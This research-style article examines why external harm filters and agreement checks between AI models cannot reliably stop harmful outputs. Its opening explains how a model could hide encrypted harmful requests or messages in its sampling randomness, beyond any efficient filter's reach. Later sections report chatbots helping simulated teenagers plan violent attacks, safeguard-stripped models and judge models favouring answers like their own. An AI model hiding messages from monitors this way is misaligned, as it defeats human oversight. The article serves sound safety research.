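Hidden messages belong to a wider class of harms that no outside filter can reliably detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models defeat every efficient filter, whether it checks prompts or answers. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, calculations that take a set amount of time no matter how many computers work on them.

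A well-known time-lock puzzle starts with a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and a random number *r*. Solving it means computing

r^(2^t) mod *n*

Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row.

To attack a prompt filter, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose its words, so the attacker supplies these bits to one and has it write an innocent-looking prompt. The model under attack recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, or even tell the prompt from a normal one.

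This attack works only if the filter uses much less computation than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) express this condition by giving the model a running time of *t* and the filter *t* raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1. If the power is one half, a model that runs for a million steps has a filter that runs for a thousand. In the conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that real filters meet this condition. The largest filter in Meta's Llama Guard 4 series has about 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and they describe leading chat models as significantly larger.

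The result for output filters is stronger because it holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. For any harmless model, there is another model whose answers are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the harmless model's answers. The construction hides a message in the random bits used to generate each answer, and locks it with a puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve.

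This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that neither the model nor the filter can use the measure of harm, which can take far longer to run than either of them. Ball and colleagues compare the measure to nature, which eventually reveals an answer's consequences. They choose both the measure and the malicious model to make the proof work.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct for prompt filters may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and in the 2026 version they say that auditors should have access to a model's internals.

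The theorem means that an operator cannot promise that a harm classifier will catch every harmful answer from every possible model. It does not show that the classifier will miss a poison recipe written in plain English. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harder cases include their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. Checking whether models agree would not catch that plan either if the other models also proposed the exclusion.

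Agreement between models helps with the locked messages in the proof, because a harmless model would almost never produce text whose random bits contained a valid one. If enough of the models are harmless and all of them report accurate probabilities, consensus sampling keeps the risk of releasing such a text very low, even though no efficient filter can detect it.

### A version that never abstains

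Consensus sampling is hard to use because it often abstains, and Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to remove these abstentions in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. Their algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same *R* rounds but records every rejected answer and its acceptance probability. If all the rounds fail, it takes up to *s* rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each answer, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities that the models assigned to it, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

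The final choice ignores the lowest probabilities so that hostile models can't block a good answer by assigning it a very low one. But hostile models can still promote a bad answer by assigning it a high probability. Suppose there are three models, two of them assumed safe, and two rounds. One round produces the tampered answer from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.90, and the other produces an ordinary answer, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05. If the algorithm rejects both, it compares the largest probability for each, 0.90 against 0.20, and returns the tampered answer. With more rounds, better candidates would often displace the tampered answer before this final comparison.

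Cui and colleagues prove that the risk is at most

*R* × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × (risk of the final choice)

They argue that the last term is negligible because Z is above zero and the number of rounds, R, can grow. But Z can be extremely small when answers are long. If Z is one in a million, (1 − Z)ᴿ is still 99.99% after 100 rounds, and almost all of the risk comes from the final choice, which the theorem does not limit.

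In their experiments, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% to 83% of trials, depending on the setting. Reliable Consensus Sampling goes through the same rounds first, so it must have fallen back on the final choice about as often.

The main result is an average "safe rate" of 77%, compared with 13% for consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of trials in which the final answer came from a model that the researchers had labelled safe. They built the safe models from the output probabilities of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and made the unsafe models by distorting those probabilities. No person or classifier judged whether any answer was harmful, so a harmful answer from a model labelled safe would have counted as safe.

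Cui and colleagues deliberately left out such judgements because nobody can prove that a judge is correct. That is reasonable for a paper about proofs, but it means the safe rate measures where an answer came from, not what it contains.

An abstention also lowers the safe rate, although it releases no answer. The share of trials that released an answer from an unsafe model is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

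| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe rate | Consensus sampling: answer from an unsafe model | Reliable version: safe rate | Reliable version: answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling released more answers from unsafe models than consensus sampling did in every setting, and about twice as many when the unsafe models colluded. It also released far more answers from safe models. When the unsafe models colluded, fewer than one in ten of the answers consensus sampling released came from a safe model, compared with about two in three for the reliable version. On these figures, an operator who needs an answer every time would prefer the reliable version, while one who can go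 without an answer, and for whom a single tampered answer would be very harmful, would prefer consensus sampling, which can abstain.

Cui and colleagues also propose an extension that learns from past answers. When an evaluation shows that a released answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and leaves that model out of similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it singled out were unsafe. The extension cannot work from the models' probabilities alone, because something outside the group must first judge an answer unsafe.

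## Experiments: how often different models make the same mistake

Voting and consensus sampling both work better when models make different mistakes. To test how often models make the same mistake, researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions, because a program can easily check which answers are wrong and whether two wrong answers match.

Different models can fail on the same question, and they can also give the same wrong answer. An agreement check can catch the failure only if their wrong answers differ.

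### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

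When two models both got a Helm question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models guessing among them would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 13%, but the average pair still matched 42% of the time. Some pairs match for an obvious reason. Two Llama models from Meta, for example, are related, and they matched on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99.8%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

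*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is for groups of failing models, so it is only loosely comparable with the 60% for pairs on Helm.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) ran a smaller test comparing OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 14 questions they both missed (71%). Ding estimated that 38% would match by chance, given each model's preference for particular answer letters. The result for the smallest Claude model was similar. The largest gave the same wrong answer as gpt-4.1 to 6 of the 12 questions they both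 missed, which was not statistically significant.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, because they often include wrong options designed to be tempting. Kim and colleagues also tried a task without such options, in which 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' choices had been unrelated.

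Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, which would make the shared rejections correct. But the researchers also rated a sample of the CVs themselves, and the models tended to deviate from those ratings in similar ways. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their deviations was about 0.65.

### More accurate models share more of their mistakes

An operator who uses models from different companies may still get many shared mistakes. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised the match rate by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. Their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies match on 60% of their shared errors, and that this rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company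 added about 7 points and sharing a basic design added about 8.

Raw agreement cannot show whether strong models share more mistakes, because two strong models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

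The observed agreement on a question is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adding up the products. The measure uses the average over all questions.

The chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. For questions with *m* options,

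chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1)

The first term is the probability that both models are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option. For example, suppose two pairs of models each have an observed agreement of 75% on four-option questions.

| Average probability on the correct option | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | CAPA |
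|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for both models | 65% | 75% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 for both models | 33% | 75% | 0.63 |

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. The weaker pair scores higher because accuracy explains less of its agreement. An older measure, error consistency, also corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

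Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models on Colombian law gave similar answers. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, grouped with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this study used raw agreement, which would group strong models together even if their mistakes had nothing in common.

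Faulty test questions could explain part of the trend. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. As models improve, such questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Ding found science questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled, and Manrique and colleagues found a tax question with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". CAPA's chance term also assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so one tempting wrong option can raise the score of any pair.

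Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without a reference solution. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

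### When agreement picks out correct answers

The strongest evidence for agreement comes from Liu's tests of panels of models from different companies. Liu had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and the solution it scored highest was right 30% of the time. The answer preferred by a panel of four models was right 56.7% of the time, the best result possible with those candidates. The panel also did at least as well as four models trained specifically to score solutions.

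Liu then checked that the gain came from using different models. With the number of answers and average accuracy held equal, different models beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on the same competition. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families.

Agreement can also help a system decide when to abstain. Liu measured how often a panel of four was right when it was unanimous.

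| Test | Unanimous answers that were correct | Questions with a unanimous wrong answer (the shared-error floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500, a broader mathematics test | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| Broad knowledge, ten options | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The 3% for science is low partly because the panel was rarely unanimous. The two percentages imply that it agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions and was wrong on 6 of those, so a user who saw only the unanimous answers would have received a wrong one nearly a quarter of the time.

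On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, lower than the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources, not from consensus.

Ding's main study found only a weak link between agreement and correctness. People on a graduate computer science course ran models from the gpt-4.1 family 50 times on each question, producing 265,000 samples. Ding then calculated how well agreement among the 50 answers predicted whether the most common answer was correct. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking.

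The largest model in the family gave the most consistent answers but not the most accurate ones. On 77% of the science questions, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. At the same level of agreement, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini was wrong on 36% of questions. Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in every ordering for only 35% of them.

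Errors that a model repeats every time are especially hard to catch by checking whether its answers are consistent. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), earlier researchers found that detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on such errors.

### Why these results differ

The results differ partly because the studies compared the vote with different things. On Colombian law, the vote scored lower than the best of the 15 models, but it beat 11 of them and scored about 10 percentage points above their average. The weakest model was right on only 58% of the questions, yet its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when a panel is very unequal, but points out that an operator rarely knows in advance which member is strongest. Manrique and colleagues knew because legal experts had reviewed the questions and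 their answers.

Agreement can also be used to decide whether to answer at all, rather than to choose an answer by vote. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on 5. A system that released only unanimous answers would therefore have been right on at least 95% of the questions it answered, but would have left about two-thirds of all the questions unanswered.

Models are also more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are fewer plausible wrong answers. The competition problems in Liu's tests have answers from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes usually reach different numbers. A four-option question has only three wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can succeed even when most answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are spread out. But if one model favours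 a particular wrong answer, taking more samples from it only adds votes for that answer.

This is also why Ding's results and Liu's do not conflict. Ding mostly measured one model's agreement with itself, while Liu compared different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula to convert *N* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

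Here ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. With Liu's correlations, four samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes, and four models from different families are equivalent to about 1.7. Even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.47 would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.47, or about 2.1, independent votes.

The formula uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it understates the value of a panel whose wrong answers differ. On the 2024 competition, four models that each answered once reached 70% accuracy, while 32 samples from one model reached 43%.

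### Similarity between open-ended answers

Most requests to a chatbot do not come with a list of options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a short product description. They compared embeddings to measure how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies, even used some of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases.

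Answers to unrelated requests had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline by scoring pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was about 0.7 in the original models' answers. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

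The models still converge. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Nobody yet knows whether people's answers would be more varied. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI wrote most of the submissions.

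This matters for any filter that measures agreement by similarity of meaning. If a river and a thief can count as the same answer, instructions for a dangerous act and a warning against it might too, since both discuss the same subject in similar words. The wording of the request also affects the score. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, asking for an unexpected image increased the variety of answers, as scored by the same kind of measure.

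### Correct answers that are dangerous

All the studies that marked answers right or wrong treat agreement on a correct answer as a success, but when the request is for how to make a nerve agent, such agreement would be the worst outcome. Greater accuracy increases this danger, because models that comply with the request are then more likely to agree on instructions that work.

The figures for shared mistakes also don't measure how often models fail to refuse the same request. The tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning on questions that a model has little reason to refuse. Two models may both answer the same dangerous request even if they have no factual errors in common, and a shared misconception about chemistry doesn't mean they will refuse the same requests. Measuring agreement on harm requires asking the models dangerous questions and judging their answers against a policy.

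## Tests in which every model gave the harmful answer

Several models can give the same harmful answer because they make the same mistake, contain the same dangerous information, comply with the same request, or learned the same behavior in training. These causes need different remedies. Improving models' medical knowledge would correct a shared misdiagnosis, but improving their knowledge of chemistry would make them more likely to give the same instructions for making a poison.

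Many tests report only how often each model gave a harmful answer. If most models give harmful answers most of the time, some requests probably get one from every model, but showing this requires results for individual requests.

### Radiology models that made the same dangerous mistake

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. The questions describe patients and scans in words, and each has four or five options. A radiologist marked an option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Wrong options did not automatically get this label, so the study can separate dangerous errors from other wrong answers.

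Without sources, the average model answered 26.5% of the questions wrong and chose a high-risk option on 12.0%, so a little under half of its wrong answers were high-risk.

The researchers also formed four groups of three models and had each group answer by majority vote. Each group answered once without sources and once with standard retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and adds them to the question. All figures in the table are shares of the 200 questions.

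| Group of three | Sources | Vote was wrong | Vote was high-risk | All three chose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models, three companies | None | 13.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| | Retrieval | 14.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Large models, three companies | None | 14.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| | Retrieval | 13.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen models of three sizes | None | 20.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| | Retrieval | 17.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
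| Mixed sizes, three companies | None | 20.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| | Retrieval | 13.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| **Average** | None | 17.0% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| | Retrieval | 14.5% | 5.5% | 6.5% |

The unanimous figures for the mixed-size group follow from the averages that Wind and colleagues report.

Retrieval made wrong votes and high-risk votes rarer on average, but it made unanimous wrong answers slightly more common. One possible reason is that all three models received the same passages for each question, so a misleading passage could steer them all towards the same option.

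An agreement check might have helped little with the group of large models, which came from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. With retrieval, the group's vote was wrong on 26 questions, and on 18 of these all three models chose the same wrong option. A filter that released only unanimous answers would have stopped only the other eight.

The voting groups made fewer high-risk errors than the average of all 34 models, but on average they did slightly worse than their own best member.

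### How many of the unanimous errors were dangerous

Wind and colleagues write that many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous. They infer this from the two rates, which are similar for most groups. But similar rates don't show that the errors fell on the same questions.

Without sources, the large models' vote was wrong on 29 questions. Of these errors, 15 were high-risk and 14 were unanimous. These counts allow anywhere from none to all 14 of the unanimous errors to have been high-risk. If unanimous errors were as likely to be high-risk as the group's other errors, about seven would have been both. With retrieval, the same group made 18 unanimous errors but only 10 high-risk ones, so at least eight of the unanimous errors were not high-risk.

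Results for single questions give firmer evidence that dangerous errors coincide. On one question about a child's brain scan, all 34 models were wrong and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. Three models picked at random from the 34 would all have chosen a high-risk option 91% of the time. On a question about a chest scan, all 34 models were again wrong, but only 27 chose a high-risk option.

On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models chose a high-risk option. Those questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of all the high-risk answers. Uneven difficulty of this kind also makes separately written programs fail together.

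The models' confidence did little to distinguish harmful answers from correct ones. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly, with 100% meaning that it always chose the same option. Without sources, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk ones. When the models received a report from a more elaborate, multi-step search, the averages were 96.8% and 93.0%. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors made without sources had a confidence of at least 80%, so a filter that approved answers at that level would have released most of them.

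Giving the models good evidence worked much better. When each question came with a short explanation a clinician had written to support the correct answer, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. No real product could match this, because the clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the explanations. Adding one distracting sentence to each explanation raised high-risk errors to 3.5%.

The test is limited as evidence about unanimous harm because it offers only four or five options, which makes models more likely to choose the same wrong answer than they would be in free text. The main results also depend on one radiologist's labels, although a second radiologist, who had not seen those labels, labelled every option again as a check.

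A shared misdiagnosis is also hard for a harm classifier to catch, because the text may look like ordinary medical advice, with no weapon, threat or abuse to recognise. The gain from the clinicians' explanations suggests that the classifier would need medical evidence to check the answer against.

### Accurate models agree on dangerous facts

If a question has one correct answer, models that know it will agree. How often they must agree can be worked out from their accuracy. Let e₁ to eₖ be the error rates of *k* models on the same test. Then

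share of questions that all *k* models answer correctly ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)

The number of questions that at least one model gets wrong cannot exceed the models' total number of errors, however those errors are related. So if three models are each right on 90% of the questions, all three must be right on at least 70% of them. At 97% accuracy, the minimum rises to 91%.

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to diagnose 100 written cases of eye disease. The models averaged 90.8% accuracy, so all four must have been right on at least 63 of the cases.

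The same arithmetic applies to tests of hazardous knowledge, which cover subjects such as dangerous biology and chemistry. If three models each scored 90% on such a test, all three would correctly answer a shared set of at least 70% of the questions. We can infer from this that the models would agree if they answered, but a multiple-choice score does not show whether a chatbot would give a stranger the same information in full.

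A model that refuses to answer may still contain the information. Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, has tested models that anyone can download and alter. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, two of them refused to explain how to radicalise someone gradually, but copies with their safeguards removed gave numbered steps. If refusals are all that stop two models from giving the same information, removing the refusals from both would probably lead to similar answers.

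### The same dangerous request sent to many chatbots

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and CNN tested whether ten popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. *From school maps to metal shrapnel*, in The Indian Express, describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations and bombings.

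Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026). The other two, Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more than half of the time. Therefore, fewer than half of the requests could have received help from all ten chatbots, and the published totals don't show that any did.

Smaller panels could easily have been unanimous in helping. Perplexity and Meta AI each helped in all 18 scenarios. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that they helped in 100% and 97% of responses, respectively. If every chatbot received the same requests, both helped on at least 97% of them. If the panel also included any one of the other six chatbots that usually helped, all three would have helped on more than 47% of the requests.

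These figures measure whether the chatbots helped, not whether their answers matched. Two chatbots could both help an attacker but give different advice. A filter that compared their answers closely might withhold both, but only because the advice differed.

The results describe the products as they were in late 2025. Google said that the tests used an older model that no longer powers Gemini, and that its current model had responded appropriately to most of the prompts. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

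Tech Against Terrorism's researchers benchmarked far more models, putting 627 questions to 162 of them. *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported the results in October. Of the 134 models the organisation ranked, only two passed, both from Anthropic. LBC reports that 41 models gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information, and that 24 gave a complete answer to a user who announced that he was a terrorist planning mass harm.

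The benchmark includes copies of models with their safeguards removed, so those numbers don't describe commercial chatbots in general. They don't show unanimity either, as the organisation's director said that the best models refused almost everything.

But an operator consults three or four models, not 134, so the refusals of the best models protect users only if the panel includes one of them. If it does, and the filter requires every model to agree, a single refusal stops the harmful answer. This is the best case for an agreement check against dangerous requests, and consensus sampling relies on something similar when it assumes that only one model is safe. The protection still depends on one model's judgement about harm, and it disappears whenever that model fails to refuse. A majority vote would not provide it, since two compliant models would outvote the one that refused.

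Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 and got popular chatbots to draw up detailed attack plans in less than half a day.

### Small models that predict a larger model's failure

If a request that gets harmful help from one model tends to get it from others, a small model that takes little compute can give early warning. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

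Before the main model starts work on a user's request, one or more small models write several draft answers. A guard then reads the request and the drafts and decides whether to let the request through. The drafts help because an answer reveals what the user is asking for, even when a disguised request can look innocent on its own. Using small models is faster than waiting for the main model to finish.

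The researchers built the safeguard after studying how well attacks carry over from one model to another. They generated 30,000 attack prompts against three large models and gave them to six small ones. The small models produced harmful answers at varying rates, but the pattern of harmful drafts still separated attacks from ordinary requests.

The safeguard reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with a guard that read only the request. The reduction varied widely between settings, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. Both guards were 98% accurate on harmless requests.

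Small models may comply because they have had little training in refusal, so their failures are weak evidence that several leading models would fail on the same request. The large models in the study were also older ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Still, the design makes good use of shared failures, because finding the same dangerous instructions in every draft gives the guard stronger evidence for blocking the request. A filter that relied on agreement would be more likely to release the answer.

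### Habits that models share

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support what they already think. Chatbots from different companies can therefore all learn to go along with users, even if the companies never share data. This is risky when someone is distressed or angry and needs to hear an objection.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attacks on mosques in New Zealand, has built a test called Elevate. It examines what happens when a user brings a chatbot a grievance, and whether the conversation could move that person towards violence. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), an adviser to the foundation discusses the use of Elevate on 11 chatbots.

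In the CCDH audit, researchers imitated teenagers who showed clear signs of mental distress. Most of the chatbots helped with the users' violent plans, but most did not urge the users to carry them out. Open encouragement came largely from Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters and encouraged violence in seven instances.

Models can also err in a less obvious way, by leaving things out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading general models and four tools designed for clinicians on a medical benchmark built from 100 cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. At least three physicians rated each possible action for how much it would help or harm the patient. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the models and tools. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such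 as failing to order an important test.

Some of these omissions seem to come from how models answer rather than from gaps in their knowledge. General models did better when the researchers asked for complete answers. The strict scoring also often counted a step as missing if the model had only implied it. Wu and colleagues suggest that models, like general doctors, may not treat follow-up and counselling as part of what the question requires.

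The benchmark gives error rates for each system, so it doesn't show how often every model left out the same step for the same patient. If all three did, their answers would match and an agreement check would flag nothing. A harm classifier could also miss the error, because the harm comes from a missing step. To catch it, the classifier would need information about what a complete answer should include.

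### Medical panels that reduced harm

Combining models has reduced medical harm in some tests. Misaghi and colleagues arranged 12 models into three councils of four, using a version of Karpathy's llm-council program. The models in each council ranked one another's anonymized answers, and a chair model then wrote a final diagnosis and treatment plan.

A response counted as harmful if it could have harmed the patient, and the grading rules treated a wrong diagnosis as harmful. The table compares each council with the average of its own members.

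| Council | Harmful responses, members on average | Harmful responses, council |
|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Faster commercial models | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Openly available models | 38.5% | 22.0% |

The improvement over the average member is large, but the average is easier to beat than the best member. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful responses in 9% of cases, compared with 16% for the council that included it.

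An AI model graded all the responses against reference answers from eye specialists. A second AI judge found more harm overall, with rates of 19%, 21% and 36% for the councils, but each council still did better than its members' average. The two judges agreed only moderately on which responses were harmful.

The councils were better at removing bad advice than at supplying what was missing. Across all three, harm from omissions alone fell from about 13.8% of responses to 9.7%, while harm that included an unsafe recommendation fell from about 17.2% to 6.3%. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a search for consensus can discard a useful finding because only one model raised it. A filter that kept only the points on which every model agreed would lose more of these findings.

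NOHARM also tested teams, using leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, a model reviewed its own answer. In others, a second model revised the first one's work, or one model combined several independent answers. Teams did not always do better than the best single model, and a badly arranged team could do worse. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

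Wu and colleagues compared teams of the same size with the same final reviewer and found that reviewing another model's work scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review. The score rewarded appropriate recommendations and penalised harmful ones and omissions, with severe errors weighted 24 times as heavily as mild ones. The researchers think different models make partly uncorrelated errors, which a reviewer can then catch. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than whether the models differed.

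These results fit with the disappointing votes in the radiology test. The radiology groups only counted choices, so a mistake that two members shared would win. A chair or reviewer reads what the models wrote and can accept one model's warning even when the other three missed the problem. But when every model makes the same dangerous mistake, the reviewer has no disagreement to investigate and has to recognise the mistake alone.

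## How a harm classifier is built

A harm classifier has to recognise a dangerous answer from its content, because every other model may have given the same answer. Developers write a policy, collect and label examples that break it and examples that don't, and train a model on them. Then they choose a score threshold and decide what happens to text that scores above it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of this work at Anthropic. It describes two classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from Anthropic's Claude models. One classifier reads the request and the other reads the answer.

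### Writing the policy

Anthropic's policy, which it calls a constitution, lists restricted and permitted classes of content in ordinary English. The version that Sharma and colleagues print covers only chemical weapons. The restricted classes include acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on their sale. The permitted classes include school chemistry, household products and the chemistry of cooking.

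The permitted list also includes crimes, such as hacking into hospitals and making a fake ID. These count as harmless here because they have nothing to do with chemical weapons. A low score from this classifier therefore doesn't mean an answer is acceptable. An operator who wants to stop forgery needs another classifier or a broader policy.

The permitted list helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding examples generated from it, instead of relying only on a general pool of ordinary conversations, improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained without examples of innocent chemistry gives innocent chemistry high scores. The operator then has to raise the threshold to let it through, which also lets more attacks through.

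This suggests a way to improve the policy over time. In preliminary tests, the researchers looked for harmless topics that the classifier tended to block, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false alarms.

### Generating examples and labels

Sharma and colleagues generated most of the training examples with a "helpful-only" language model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse. The model wrote requests for each class in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Each example was labeled with the class it was written for, so nobody had to label every example by hand.

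Another model then removed refusals and off-topic text. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal left among the harmful answers would train the classifier to block refusals.

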